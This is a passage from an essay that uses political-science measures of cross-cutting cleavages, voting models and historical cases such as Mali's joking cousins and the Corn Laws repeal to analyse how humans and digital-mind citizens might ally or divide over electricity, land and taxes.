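The speed at which digital minds run could make some of these splits appear sooner. A mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human would experience the ten years it takes to build a flood defence as 10,000 years, and might see little point in paying for it. A slow mind, or one that expected to live for centuries, could care about the climate of 2300 more than any human voter does. Digital citizens might therefore disagree with each other about long-term environmental questions at least as much as they disagreed with humans.

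## Would all these issues fall along one line?

A vote on gas turbines near homes might divide humans from digital citizens, while a vote on flood defences might unite them. These issues would fall along one line only if most votes closely followed the human/digital divide and the same people stayed on the same side each time. We can only use hypothetical numbers to explore how humans and digital citizens would vote. The other evidence comes from formal models of voting and from data on American voters and legislators, all of whom are human.

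### Two measures of cross-cutting

Suppose 600 humans and 400 digital citizens vote on whether a hospital should get the region's next 100 megawatts. Humans support the hospital by 540 to 60, and digital citizens oppose it by 360 to 40. They also vote on whether to bid for the Olympic Games. Humans support the bid by 360 to 240, and digital citizens split 200 to 200.

In 1970 the political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor proposed an index that measures the share of all pairs of people who are on the same side of one division and on opposite sides of the other. Two humans who disagree about the hospital are such a pair, and so are a human and a digital citizen who agree about it. In the hospital vote, 900 people side with most of their own kind and 100 do not. A pair counts if it has one person from the 900 and one from the 100, which gives 90,000 of the 499,500 possible pairs, or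 18%.

For a large electorate, Selway (2011), in *The Measurement of Cross-cutting Cleavages and Other Multidimensional Cleavage Structures*, gives the index as

Σ*k*² + Σ*v*² − 2Σ*c*²

where *k* is each kind's share of the population, *v* is each side's share of the vote, and *c* is the share of people in each combination of kind and side. For the hospital vote, this is 0.520 + 0.513 − 0.853 = 0.18.

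Selway's own measure compares the actual votes with those we would expect if kind made no difference. Since 58% of all voters supported the hospital, we would expect 348 of the 600 humans to support it. In fact 540 did, a difference of 192, and the other three combinations of kind and vote differ from their expected numbers by the same amount. Squaring each difference, dividing it by the expected number and adding the results gives about 630. Dividing that by the 1,000 voters and taking the square root gives Cramér's V, an association score from 0 to 1. Here V is 0.79. Selway subtracts V from one, so a higher score means more cross-cutting.

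| | Hospital | Olympic bid |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, for and against | 540 to 60 | 360 to 240 |
| Digital citizens, for and against | 40 to 360 | 200 to 200 |
| Rae and Taylor's index (at most about 0.5 here) | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| Cramér's V | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Selway's cross-cutting score | 0.21 | 0.90 |

The two measures can disagree when one group or one side is very small. If humans were 90% of the electorate and 90% of each kind voted for a flood barrier, knowing whether a voter was human or digital would not help predict their vote, and Selway's score would be a perfect 1. Rae and Taylor's index would be only 0.30, because there would be few digital citizens and few opponents to form the pairs it counts. Selway's score is therefore the better test of whether a vote follows the human/digital line.

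Selway used surveys from about 120 countries to measure how far language or ethnicity cuts across religion. The average score was 0.72. Switzerland scored 0.70, because its German and French speakers include many Protestants and many Catholics. Israel had the lowest score, 0.05, because its Hebrew speakers are almost all Jewish and its Arabic speakers mostly Muslim. The hospital vote would score much closer to Israel than to Switzerland. The comparison is loose, because people change their votes more easily than their language or religion.

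### When two issues become one

One sharply divided vote does not make a lasting division, so we also need to know whether the people who vote together on the hospital vote together on the next issue.

Suppose a voter's kind is the only link between two issues. In other words, among humans alone, knowing someone's vote on one issue tells us nothing about their vote on the other, and the same is true among digital citizens. Let *h* be the human share of the electorate, *d*₁ and *d*₂ the gaps between human and digital support on the two issues, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ the standard deviations of the votes, which measure how evenly people split. The correlation between kind and the first issue is

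*r*₁ = *d*₁√(*h*(1 − *h*))/*s*₁

and *r*₂ has the same form. The correlation between the two issues is

*r*₁₂ = *h*(1 − *h*)*d*₁*d*₂/(*s*₁*s*₂) = *r*₁ × *r*₂

so it is simply the product of each issue's correlation with kind. When there are two kinds and two sides, V is the size of that correlation.

If a vote on housing land split people the way the hospital vote did, 820 of the 1,000 voters would take the same side both times, and the correlation between the votes would be 0.79 × 0.79, or 0.63. If both votes split people the way the Olympic vote did, only 512 voters would take the same side both times, barely more than chance, and the correlation would be 0.01.

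The last column below gives the share of the variation in votes on four such issues that the best single scale would capture. This share would be 25% even if the four issues were unrelated.

| Support among humans and digital citizens | Correlation with kind | Correlation between two such issues | Captured by one scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.79 | 0.63 | 72% |
| 80% and 20% | 0.59 | 0.35 | 51% |
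| 55% and 25% | 0.30 | 0.09 | 32% |
| 60% and 50% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 26% |

Alignment falls quickly as the gap narrows. In the third row, most humans and most digital citizens are on opposite sides of every issue, yet people's positions on one issue are only weakly correlated with their positions on another. This is because many people disagree with most of their own group, and different people do so each time. Newspapers could report four votes of humans against digital citizens even though few individuals took the same side in all four.

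Digital citizens could not by themselves make all these issues fall along one line, even if they were copies who all voted the same way. If every digital citizen opposed a proposal and humans split evenly, the correlation between how people voted and whether they were human or digital would be 0.53, and votes on two such proposals would correlate at 0.29.

In a real electorate, kind would not be the only link. Party, income and region also connect opinions, and the full correlation is

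*r*₁₂ = *r*₁*r*₂ + *w*√((1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²))

where *w* is the correlation that remains after taking account of kind. If *w* were 0.2, two issues from the third row would correlate at 0.27 instead of 0.09, and most of that would have nothing to do with being human or digital. Researchers in a mixed democracy could use this as a test. If issues moved together much more than the product rule predicts, they should look for another cause, such as the parties.

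### Budgets, energy, land and the environment

No entry in the next table is based on votes by digital citizens. "Argued" means the entry follows from reasoning about needs, and "analogy" means someone has measured something similar among humans.

| Vote | Link with the human/digital line | Link with other issues |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets: equal payments or payments by need | Strong (argued) | Unknown |
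| Budgets: hospitals or public compute | Weak to moderate (analogy: older voters and schools) | Weak (analogy: American opinion) |
| Energy: disconnecting a running data centre | Strong (argued) | Unknown |
| Energy: power for a new data centre | Moderate to strong (analogy for humans, argued for digital citizens) | Strong with land and water (analogy: data-centre disputes) |
| Land: a site for a new data centre | Moderate to strong (analogy for humans, argued for digital citizens) | Strong with energy and water (analogy: data-centre disputes) |
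| Land: a nature reserve | Weak until digital citizens need the land (argued) | Unknown |
| Environment: gas turbines near homes | Strong (argued) | Strong with energy (argued) |
| Environment: flood defences | Weak (argued) | Unknown |
| Environment: a limit on waste heat | Weak now, strong if energy use grows by 30% a year (argued) | Strong with energy (argued) |

The "moderate to strong" entries depend on how united digital citizens would be. In an electorate of 600 humans and 400 digital citizens where 73% of humans opposed a data centre, as in the local votes of November 2026, V would be 0.72 if every digital citizen supported it and 0.47 if only three quarters did.

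The most likely result is one strong dimension about electricity, with several issues outside it. Most of the strong entries concern electricity, and they would tend to merge, partly through the product rule and partly because the decisions overlap. For example, a limit on waste heat also limits energy use, and a data centre needs a site as well as power. A dispute over how to calculate a basic income could join them if digital citizens depended on the payments. Flood defences and nature reserves would probably stay separate, at least while humans maintained the hardware.

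The right-hand column is less well supported than the rest of the table. We can infer from material needs that most humans would probably oppose a data centre, but not whether the humans who support it would also disagree with the human majority about hospitals.

### How issues aligned among human voters

Americans' opinions on different issues have been only loosely connected. *Partisans without Constraint* (Baldassarri and Gelman, 2008) examined opinions on 47 issues, including health insurance, abortion and defence spending, in national election surveys from 1972 to 2004. The average correlation between opinions on two issues was 0.15. It was 0.23 for issues in the same field, such as two economic questions, and 0.12 for issues in different fields. In 2004, about 40% of respondents called themselves Republicans, but only 6% of all respondents were Republicans who also called themselves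 conservative and took the conservative side on abortion, affirmative action and health policy.

Baldassarri and Gelman also measured how closely voters' views on each issue correlated with their party loyalty. This correlation averaged 0.17 and rose by 0.05 a decade, while the correlation between issues rose by only 0.02. If voters had been developing more consistent views, the two correlations should have risen at about the same rate. Baldassarri and Gelman conclude that the parties had moved apart and voters had sorted themselves between them, mostly without changing their minds. The correlation with party rose most on moral issues such as abortion, where it had been almost zero in the early 1970s.

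Opinions became more consistent among the richest third of Americans, especially on civil rights and moral issues. Among the poorest third, opinions on civil rights became only slightly more consistent, if at all. People who followed politics closely had more consistent views than those who didn't. If digital citizens had the time and ability to study every issue, their opinions might be more consistent than most humans', though they could also use what they learned to judge each issue separately.

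Voters may have caught up with the parties since 2004. In *The American Public's Growing Ideological Sophistication*, a podcast for the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, Grossmann discusses newer research finding that Americans' positions on different issues increasingly line up. A consistent division among voters could therefore develop after the parties form. A human party and a digital party might each take a position on abortion or foreign aid for tactical reasons, and each party's supporters might come to share its view.

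Politicians' votes fit a single scale much better than ordinary people's opinions do. In *Patterns of Congressional Voting*, Poole and Rosenthal (1990) analysed the recorded votes of the US Congress from 1789 to 1985. They placed legislators and vote outcomes on the same map, assuming that legislators usually vote for the outcome nearer their own position. One dimension was dominant for most of that period, though a less important second one sometimes mattered. Voteview's *"Common Space" DW-NOMINATE Scores With Bootstrapped Standard Errors* uses a two-dimensional version of this method and correctly classifies 87% of about 17 million choices by almost 12,000 legislators. Guessing that everyone voted with the winning side would have been right about 66% of the time.

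The second dimension could be a closer parallel to a division between humans and digital minds. In the mid-twentieth century, civil rights for Black Americans divided northern from southern legislators largely independently of economics, so two members who agreed on taxes might disagree on segregation. In recent Congresses, a single score from liberal to conservative accounts for most votes. Digital rights could likewise begin as a separate issue that splits every party and later become another issue on which the parties disagree. Many humans would then be on the same side as digital citizens, and the main division would be between parties rather than between humans and digital minds.

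Congress may also look more one-dimensional than it is. *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered* examines votes from 1955 to 2008 bill by bill and finds that individual bills commonly produced complex voting patterns. The liberal–conservative dimension looked more dominant when the analysis combined votes on many bills. A researcher who studied only the final votes on a mixed democracy's annual budgets could similarly miss that some humans and digital citizens had voted together on particular programmes.

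Koedam, Binding and Steenbergen point out in *Multidimensional Party Polarization in Europe* that European parties compete along several divides, though researchers usually measure polarisation along only one. A more varied electorate is also not necessarily more divided. People's opinions on different policies are less closely tied to each other in the European Union as a whole than in nearly all of its member states.

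### What one line would do to the losers

When two groups each hold a uniform view, the median voter always belongs to the larger one. If 600 humans want all the new power for hospitals and 400 digital citizens want it all for data centres, the voters in the middle of the line between those positions are human. A party that wants to win has no reason to offer a compromise, because the median voter doesn't want one. Miller (1992), in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*, calls members of the larger group permanent winners and those of the smaller group permanent losers, since the same people win every possible choice.

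Relatively few moderates could change this. If more than 100 of the 600 humans preferred to split the power, fewer than 500 voters would be left at the human end of the line, and the median voter would be a moderate. Digital citizens still would not get their first choice, but they could help defeat a proposal to give them nothing.

 

Votes on several issues can protect a minority even without moderates. Nicholas Miller (1983), in *Pluralism and Social Choice*, argued that when many issues cut across each other, today's losers have a real chance of winning later. Miller's corrected figure for *Pluralism and Social Choice* (1984) compares two electorates in which 60% of voters win each of two votes:

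| | Reinforcing | Cross-cutting |
|---|---|---|
| Win both votes | 55% | 35% |
| Win one vote | 10% | 50% |
| Lose both votes | 35% | 15% |

Suppose the votes were on hospital funding and a public archive for backups, and a party now offers to reverse both decisions. In the cross-cutting electorate, it can count on the 15% who lost both votes. Another 50% won one vote and lost the other, and the party also attracts those among them who care more about the vote they lost. If these voters make up more than 35% of the electorate, the party wins.

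The winning party could then lose to a rival that promised to restore only the hospital decision, which 60% of voters prefer. That rival could lose to another that promised to restore the archive decision too, which would bring back the original pair of policies that the first party had beaten. Voting theorists usually consider such a cycle a defect, but Miller thought it could keep a democracy stable because losers have a reason to keep taking part. In the reinforcing electorate, 55% of voters like both decisions, so no party could win by promising to reverse either one.

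Suppose again that, in the electorate of 600 humans and 400 digital citizens, being human or digital is the only thing that links a citizen's votes on different issues. After four votes like the one on the hospital, about 262 digital citizens would have lost every time, compared with only 25 after four votes like the Olympic one.

Cross-cutting issues spread victories more evenly among voters but don't increase the total. In both of Miller's electorates, the average voter wins 60% of the time. Miller later added that an equal spread of satisfaction may not make a democracy stable unless people are also at least moderately satisfied.

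Across countries, Selway found that ethnic diversity had no significant effect on economic growth where ethnicity and religion strongly cut across each other. This finding is correlational, and growth is only an indirect sign of how well groups share power.

### When crossing issues do not help

Gordon, Landa and Le Bihan (2015), in *Crosscutting Cleavages and Political Conflict*, show that more cross-cutting can leave the losers worse off. They imagine three equal factions with positions on two issues: A at (0, 0), B at (1, 1) and C at (−2, 2). A and B are closest, so they form a government and set policy halfway between them, about 2.9 units from what C wants. If C moves to (0, 4), it agrees completely with A on one issue, and Rae and Taylor's index of cross-cutting rises from 0 to 1/3. But C is now about 3.5 units from the policy, because it has moved further away on the other issue. Digital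 citizens might likewise come to agree with some humans about land while demanding far more electricity than before.

Voting on each issue separately could let different coalitions form, so that nobody loses everything. Gordon and colleagues find that this can reduce the anger of the most dissatisfied faction but sometimes increases it. It can also produce a combination of policies that every faction likes less than some alternative.

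A crossing issue also has to matter to voters. Selway's score treats all divisions as equally important. Miller measures a voter's satisfaction by counting the issues on which the voter agrees with the majority, so a digital citizen who lost on her power supply and won on the Olympic bid would count as half satisfied, even though the power supply would probably matter more to her.

The issue that matters most in politics can also change quickly. Gordon and colleagues describe how American parties in the 1830s divided mainly over tariffs and a national bank, while slavery divided each party internally. Southern Whigs voted with Democrats on slavery and against them on economics. By 1854 slavery had become the main issue in Congress. The Whig party collapsed, an antislavery Republican party replaced it, and the Civil War began seven years later. People still disagreed about tariffs but no longer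 formed alliances over them. Similarly, a long power shortage could break up alliances that humans and digital citizens had formed over other issues.

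## Which issues could cut across the line?

Humans and digital citizens would both want a reliable electricity grid and could campaign for one together, but they would become opponents if a shortage forced rationing. Nobody has observed such an alliance, so the evidence on what might sustain one comes from landowners in nineteenth-century Britain, voters in Mali and Benin, and models of elections in which people care about two issues. For everything else, we can only reason from what each group would need.

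### Reliable power and protection from attack

A blackout stops both operating theatres and digital minds. Patients, hospital staff and digital citizens could therefore vote together for spare power stations, sturdier lines and more repair crews. The alliance should last while they are deciding how much to build. It would probably end once supply fell short and the grid operator had to choose whose power to cut. Because a digital citizen with a backup can survive losing power and a patient on a ventilator can't, humans might want to cut the data centre's power every time.

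Security could unite more people. Bostrom and Shulman warn that once most of the population is digital, a successful cyberattack could amount to mass murder or alter its victims' minds. Attackers could also experiment on one copy of a mind to find its psychological weaknesses, then use them against every other copy. An attack could also harm humans by disabling the water pumps, hospital records and bank accounts that run on the same networks.

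Humans and digital citizens might still disagree about how to stop attacks. Bostrom and Shulman think society needs to be able to monitor any hardware that could house a digital mind, including privately owned computers. A human might see this as inspecting a machine, while the digital citizen running on it would see it as a search of her thoughts. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector with published source code, which would report any crime and then forget everything else about the visit. That would help only if citizens trusted the people who checked the code. An attack by digital minds on humans, or by humans on a data centre, could also make each group want protection from the other.

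### Regions

Whether two groups become allies can depend on how large they are within their country. Dunning (2008), in *Natural and Field Experiments*, describes research by the political scientist Daniel Posner on the Chewa and the Tumbuka, who live on both sides of the border between Zambia and Malawi, which colonial administrators drew without regard to who lived there. In Malawi, members of each group are less willing than in Zambia to marry into the other or vote for its candidates. Posner argues that politicians in Malawi gain by appealing to each group separately because each makes up a large share of the country's small population, while in Zambia neither is large enough to matter alone, so politicians appeal to both as easterners. He found evidence against some other explanations, such as electoral rules and missionary activity, but other differences between the two countries could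 still play a part.

Suppose a region has 600,000 human and 400,000 digital voters in a country with 50 million voters. Together they are 2% of the electorate, so the two groups would need each other to win a new transmission line from the national government. If the region were independent, they would be each other's main rivals for its electricity. The alliance would also be weaker if digital citizens made up 40% of voters throughout the country, since a national digital party would then be worth organising.

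Digital citizens might be less loyal to a region than humans are. A human with a house and a job can't easily leave when the grid deteriorates, but a digital citizen may need only spare chips elsewhere. Regional alliances would be strongest where moving was expensive, or where digital citizens owned their hardware and could not easily sell it.

### Fast and large minds against slow and small ones

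Electricity use would vary far more among digital citizens than among humans. Suppose there are 400 brain-scale digital citizens, and their electricity use is proportional to the speed at which they run. If 390 run at human speed and ten run a thousand times faster, the ten use about 96% of the group's electricity. In a shortage, the 390 could join 600 humans in voting for a tariff that charges much more per megawatt-hour for heavy use.

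Slow digital minds and humans could also agree about the pace of political change. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property kept their historical frequency but on digital timescales, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them in a normal lifetime. In a society that ran a thousand times faster than ours, an upheaval that now comes every 50 years would come about every 18 days. Humans and digital minds that ran at human speed would both have reason to want a constitution that was hard to change.

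But speed is a less stable basis for politics than species. Slow minds might hope to become fast, or might work for fast ones. A fast mind could avoid the tariff by replacing itself with a thousand copies running at human speed, if the law allowed it. It could also spend almost three years of its own time each day planning a campaign against the tariff.

A digital mind's size is harder to change than its speed. A brain emulation that needed half a megawatt would pay the highest electricity rate just to keep running. The tariff could therefore put humans and compact AI systems on one side and emulations on the other, even though emulations might have closer ties to humans than other digital citizens do.

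### Patients, colleagues and relatives

Humans who depend on digital workers would have a reason to join them in voting to keep data centres running. A patient might need a digital surgeon, nurses might work alongside her, and builders might rely on digital engineers. But people can need a worker's labour without wanting her to be free. A patient could vote for the surgeon's electricity and still oppose her right to strike. The Pathans of Swat valued the Gujars' milk and labour but kept many of them as clients or serfs. The alliance would also weaken if the hospital could replace the surgeon with software that nobody regarded as a citizen, and humans who had lost their jobs to digital workers would have little reason to join it.

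Family ties do not depend on usefulness in this way. The number of humans with a digital relative would depend heavily on copying. Suppose 100 of the 400 digital citizens are emulations of different people, and each has four close living relatives. Up to 400 of the 600 humans would then have a digital relative. If the 100 were copies of five people, at most 20 would. These ties might fade, since an emulation could outlive her children and grandchildren. An AI system built from scratch would have no human relatives unless people came to treat it as family.

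A few prominent mixed families could still influence voters who had no such ties. Adida describes a survey experiment in Benin, where President Yayi had married a woman from another ethnic group. Mentioning her ethnicity increased his support among her group. A human candidate with an emulated husband might likewise reassure digital voters, though less so if they thought she was using him to win them over.

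### An experiment with surnames in Mali

Mali has many ethnic groups, but its parties do not form along ethnic lines, and a voter's ethnicity poorly predicts their vote. *Cross-cutting cleavages and ethnic voting* (Dunning and Harrison, 2009) tests whether this is partly explained by cousinage, or joking cousinship, a custom that links families by surname, often across ethnic groups. A Malinké called Keita who meets a Bambara called Coulibaly for the first time can tease him with a standard set of jokes, as if they were relatives.

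Two actors recorded the same political speech in Bambara, the common language of the capital, Bamako. The researchers recruited people throughout the city, showed them the video and varied at random what they said about the politician's surname:

| What the viewer learned about the politician | Same ethnic group | Joking cousin |
|---|---|---|
| Surname from one of four categories | Yes | Yes |
| | Yes | No |
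| | No | Yes |
| | No | No |
| Viewer's own surname | Same surname, to test whether mere similarity mattered | |
| No surname | Not stated | Not stated |

Viewers then rated the speech and the politician's competence, likeability and intelligence, and said whether the speech made them want to vote for him. Dunning explains that choosing the surnames was difficult. In early trials, viewers correctly identified the politician's ethnic group from his surname alone 75% of the time, with more than 14 groups to choose from. They were worse at recognising cousin ties. After testing the list on 169 people and then another 47, the researchers expanded it to more than 200 viewers' surnames and tried to use only cousin ties that everyone recognised.

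Dunning and Harrison found that people considered a politician's promises more credible if he shared their ethnicity or was their joking cousin. Neither tie became the dominant basis for choosing a candidate. They argue that joking-cousin ties help keep ethnicity from deciding Malian elections. The evidence on how people react to a politician's surname is good, because the experiment assigned surnames at random. The evidence on real elections is weaker, because watching an unfamiliar politician on a screen is different from voting, and the sample was not random and included too few women.

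Cousinage has not kept the peace everywhere in Mali, either. Bridges from Bamako's *What's to love about Mali* (2013) reports that the Tuareg and the Songhay are joking cousins but have fought each other. It quotes one Malian who called their tie "non-binding".

Humans and digital citizens would have no equivalent custom at first, although an emulation might keep her surname and any joking cousins that came with it. So the experiment gives some reason to think that ties across the human/digital line could affect votes, but no reason to think that a new democracy could create those ties quickly.

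### Owning what the other group needs

Ownership could give people an interest in meeting the other group's needs without any affection for it. Suppose a citizen uses *c* megawatt-hours of electricity a year and owns a share *s* of power stations that sell *S* megawatt-hours. If the price rises by Δ*p* and sales stay the same, her income after paying for electricity changes by

(*sS* − *c*)Δ*p*

A household that owns shares in a power company gains from a higher electricity price if its share of the company's output is more than it uses. For example, a household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year would gain if it owned more than a hundred-thousandth of a company that sells a million megawatt-hours a year.

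Humans with shares in a computing company would want it to get land and power for a new data centre, and so would the digital citizens who hoped to run there. Both groups could join the construction workers, landowners and county officials who already support data centres. Digital citizens who owned farmland would want irrigation, a stable climate and human customers who could afford their crops.

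But owners and tenants also have opposing interests. Human shareholders would gain from high rents for processors, and might oppose a competitor's data centre that would bring rents down. They would then side with digital citizens on some planning applications but not others. A digital landowner might similarly vote with human farmers for high food prices, against the humans who buy the food.

### Landowners and the Corn Laws

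Britain's Corn Laws are the best historical test of whether ownership can soften this kind of conflict. They taxed imported grain, which kept grain prices and farm rents high. Landowners generally supported them, while manufacturers and workers in the towns wanted cheap bread. In May 1846, the House of Commons voted 327 to 229 to repeal the laws. Landowners made up about 80% of Parliament at the time, so most of the MPs who voted for repeal must have owned land.

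*Specific factors, capital markets, portfolio diversification and free trade* (Schonhardt-Bailey, 1991) argues that many landowners in MPs' constituencies no longer depended on agriculture alone. Some had long owned mines, which became more valuable as coal and iron exports grew. From the 1830s they could also buy railway shares on new stock exchanges outside London. By one estimate, landowners and gentlemen made up 18% of the subscribers to railway companies launched in 1844 and 1845. Railway companies also paid landowners an average of about twice the market price for their land to avoid legal battles.

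To measure this change, Schonhardt-Bailey took random samples of 162 people from the death-duty registers of 1830 and 184 from those of 1850. The share who owned stocks rose from 3.7% to 12.5%, and the number of counties with at least one stockholder rose from four to 13. She also used income-tax returns from 1814 and 1856, which covered whole constituencies and listed rural land income separately from trade and manufacturing income.

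For each place, she subtracted the share of wealth or income that came from land from the share that came from stocks or industry. This index runs from −1, for a place that depended entirely on land, to +1, for one that depended entirely on stocks or industry. She then estimated how the index related to an MP's probability of voting for free trade, holding constant the MP's party, the district's economic make-up in the early 1830s and the effects of the 1832 electoral reform.

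| Vote | Estimate from death duties | Estimate from tax returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1834, to set up a committee on the Corn Laws | 0.24 (0.94) | 0.48 (1.81) |
| February 1846, on whether to proceed with repeal | 0.67 (2.25) | 1.24 (3.60) |
| May 1846, final Commons vote on repeal | 0.56 (1.88) | 1.06 (3.16) |

The numbers in brackets are t-ratios, which divide each estimate by its standard error. A t-ratio above about 2 would rarely occur by chance. If an MP was equally likely to vote either way in May 1846, a constituency index half a point higher would have raised his chance of supporting repeal to about 61% using the death-duty estimate and 70% using the tax returns.

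These results fit the idea that outside investments softened landowners' opposition, but they do not establish it. A constituency's index could rise because its landowners bought railway shares, or because new factory owners moved in while the landowners' investments stayed the same. The tax returns don't show which happened. The death-duty records describe individuals, but Schonhardt-Bailey had to average them by county, with only a few people in each. Her later figures come from 1850 and 1856, after the vote they are supposed to explain.

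Changes over time provide weaker support than differences between places. In the death-duty data, MPs from boroughs (mostly towns) were more likely to vote for repeal where the index had grown, but county MPs were not. In the tax returns, the pattern was the other way round. Schonhardt-Bailey suggests reasons for this but acknowledges that the statistical results are unimpressive and her interpretation is speculative. She also found that MPs' own fortunes had changed too slowly to confirm that they were voting in the interest of their personal investments.

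Repeal had other causes too. In her later book, *From the Corn Laws to Free Trade*, Schonhardt-Bailey attributes it to interests, ideas and institutions acting together. *Critical Juncture Theory and the Repeal of the British Corn Laws* describes other accounts that attribute repeal mainly to one of these.

The parallel with digital citizens is closest for wealthy people in conflicts over income. A landowner with railway shares could lose rent without going hungry. Tenant farmers and landowners close to insolvency could not diversify, and Schonhardt-Bailey expected them to remain firm supporters of the Corn Laws. Similarly, humans without savings could remain opposed to data centres while richer humans invested in them. She also expected people who invest indirectly, through banks that spread money across many industries, to have weaker preferences about trade. If so, owning a share of some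 data centres through a pension fund would probably change few people's votes.

### Rich and poor voters

If ownership brought rich humans and rich digital citizens together, poor humans and poor digital citizens could form their own alliance. Both might want to tax the profits of power stations and guarantee everyone a minimum supply of electricity. Together they could easily be a majority, though that would not guarantee that they got the taxes they wanted.

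Roemer (1998), in *Why the poor do not expropriate the rich*, explains why. He imagines two parties, Labour for the poor and the Christian Democrats for the rich, which compete on taxes and religion. A simple way to write a voter's well-being in such a model is

(1 − *t*)*w* + *tμ* − (*α*/2)(*z* − *a*)²

where *t* is the tax rate, *w* is the voter's income and *μ* is the average income, because the government divides the tax revenue equally. The last part measures how far the government's religious policy, *z*, is from the policy the voter wants, *a*. The salience of religion is *α*.

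If religion doesn't matter, everyone with a below-average income gains from a higher tax. That is usually most people, because a few very rich people raise the average. If taxes also did nothing to discourage work, Labour would propose a tax rate of 100%. As religion becomes more important, voters with strong religious views increasingly choose a party for its religious policy, so both parties have to compete for voters whose religious views are in the middle. If those voters are richer than average, Labour has to lower its tax rate to win them, possibly to zero, even though most of the electorate would still prefer 100%.

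The division between humans and digital citizens could play the part of religion. Suppose one party wants high taxes and more power for data centres, and its opponent wants low taxes and puts human electricity needs first. Among 100 voters, 70 want high taxes, but some people care more about electricity:

| Voters | Number | Want high taxes | Vote for the high-tax party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor humans | 40 | 40 | 15 |
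| Rich humans | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor digital citizens | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Rich digital citizens | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 48 |

The high-tax party loses by 52 votes to 48. If it halves its proposed tax, it might lose two poor humans but win five more rich digital citizens, which would give it 51 votes. The 70 voters who wanted high taxes would then get only half of what they wanted, even though their party had won.

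This could also help digital citizens. A party of the human majority might want to reserve all new electricity for humans. If taxes became the more important issue, the party would have to compete for voters with moderate views on tax. If many of those voters were digital citizens, or humans with shares in computing, the party would have a reason to offer data centres some of the power. Digital citizens could then get more electricity even if no human changed their mind about who should have it.

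Roemer and Lee (2004), in *Racism and redistribution in the United States*, used survey data to fit a model of this kind to American elections from 1976 to 1992. They estimate that without racism among voters, the income-tax rate would have been 11 to 18 percentage points higher. About half the difference came from the policy bundle effect, in which some white voters who wanted redistribution voted Republican because they preferred the party's position on race. The rest came from the anti-solidarity effect, in which voters opposed redistribution because they thought it would help minorities they considered undeserving. These figures depend on the model, since nobody can observe the same elections without racism. Both effects have counterparts in a democracy shared with digital minds. Poor humans might vote for a low-tax party because it put humans first, or might oppose a basic income because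 digital citizens would receive it too.

The number of parties also matters. Roemer and Lee note that southern Democrats once offered poor white voters both redistribution and conservative racial policies. Two-party systems often make voters choose between such positions, while proportional representation makes it easier for a new party to combine them. According to Good Authority, Ana De La O and Jonathan Rodden found that churchgoing was linked to voting against the left especially among the poor, mainly in European countries with proportional representation. Under proportional representation, poor humans might be able to vote for both higher taxes and human priority on the grid. They would have less need to compromise with poor digital citizens before an election, though their party might still need digital votes in parliament to form a government.

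### When survival outweighs everything else

The main objection to relying on any of these alliances is that some issues matter far more than others. A digital citizen who agrees with her human neighbours about schools, taxes and the Olympic Games will not vote with them to disconnect the data centre she runs on. Robertson and Pop-Eleches (2011), in *Cross-cutting Cleavages and Ethnic Conflict*, argue from survey experiments in Kyrgyzstan that cross-cutting divisions are not enough on their own to produce cooperation between ethnic groups.

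How much a survival need affects a digital mind's vote depends on how securely that need is met. Suppose she agrees with a mostly human party on four issues, each worth 5 points to her, and that losing her power supply would be a loss of 100 points. If she thinks the party's victory would add a 10% chance of losing power, her expected loss is 10 points. That is less than the 20 points she gains on the four issues, so she still votes for the party. If she thinks the added risk is above 20%, she votes against it. The same is true of a human who fears losing her heating.

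Issues that cut across the line are therefore likely to unite humans and digital minds when supplies are secure but not when they run short, which is when a divided democracy would need them most. Alliances over property or the pace of political change would probably break first. Family ties might last longer, because a mother could care about her child's survival as much as her own. An alliance against attack could also last through a shortage if the attackers threatened both groups.

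A guaranteed minimum of electricity for everyone would strengthen all these alliances, even if it created no new ones. Citizens who trusted the guarantee to last through both a shortage and a change of government could base their votes on other issues.

### Making needs overlap on purpose

A government could also try to give humans and digital citizens more needs in common. During the Texas blackouts of February 2021, some homes kept their power because they shared a circuit with a hospital. A city could put homes, hospitals and digital citizens' servers on the same protected circuits, so that none could be cut off without the others. It could also heat homes with waste heat from a data centre, as Odense in Denmark does, which gives residents a practical reason to want the data centre to keep running in winter.

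Shared systems can also fail for everyone at once. If the data centre shuts down, the homes it heats will go cold unless they have a spare boiler. But a spare boiler would also make residents less dependent on the digital minds, so the city would have to choose between making each group safer and giving it a larger stake in the other's safety. Sharing circuits seems the better option where the city can also afford backup generators for both groups.

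Humans and digital citizens could both own the power station and still disagree about the price of electricity. In the earlier example of a region with 100 megawatts, humans used 29 and digital citizens used 71. Suppose the region has 60 humans and 40 digital citizens, each with an equal share of the power station. Humans then own 60 megawatts of output, which is more than they use, so they gain from a higher price, while digital citizens own only 40 and lose from it. Equal ownership would stop rising prices from impoverishing humans, but the two groups would still want opposite things, because in a region that owns and uses all of its own electricity, one person's gain from a price rise is always another's loss. For the issue to cut across the human/digital line, ownership would have to vary within each group, so that both contained people who gained and people who lost.

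Citizens would also have to keep their shares. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for state companies in the early 1990s, many people sold them cheaply, and a small number of investors acquired much of the country's industry. A rule against selling would prevent that, but would also stop a poor citizen from using her share to pay for an emergency. The government would need a rule for copies too, or digital citizens could acquire most of the power station by copying themselves.

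The most ambitious approach is to influence what new citizens want. Bostrom and Shulman favour creating minds whose preferences do not conflict strongly with existing ones, so that an arrangement that broadly satisfies everyone remains possible. They think this matters more for minds with greater power or higher moral status. For example, a developer might avoid making minds with an unlimited desire for speed or copies, or might make minds that care about human health.

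The objection is that this shapes citizens to suit the people already there. The existing population, or the companies it allows to build minds, would be choosing the voters who are supposed to choose the government. Suppose 35 of 60 humans favour a policy and 25 oppose it. If developers then create 40 digital citizens who support it, the vote becomes 75 to 25, and the human minority loses any realistic chance of winning later. Developers could also make digital citizens who are content with very little electricity. These citizens might never complain, but that would not prove the allocation was fair.

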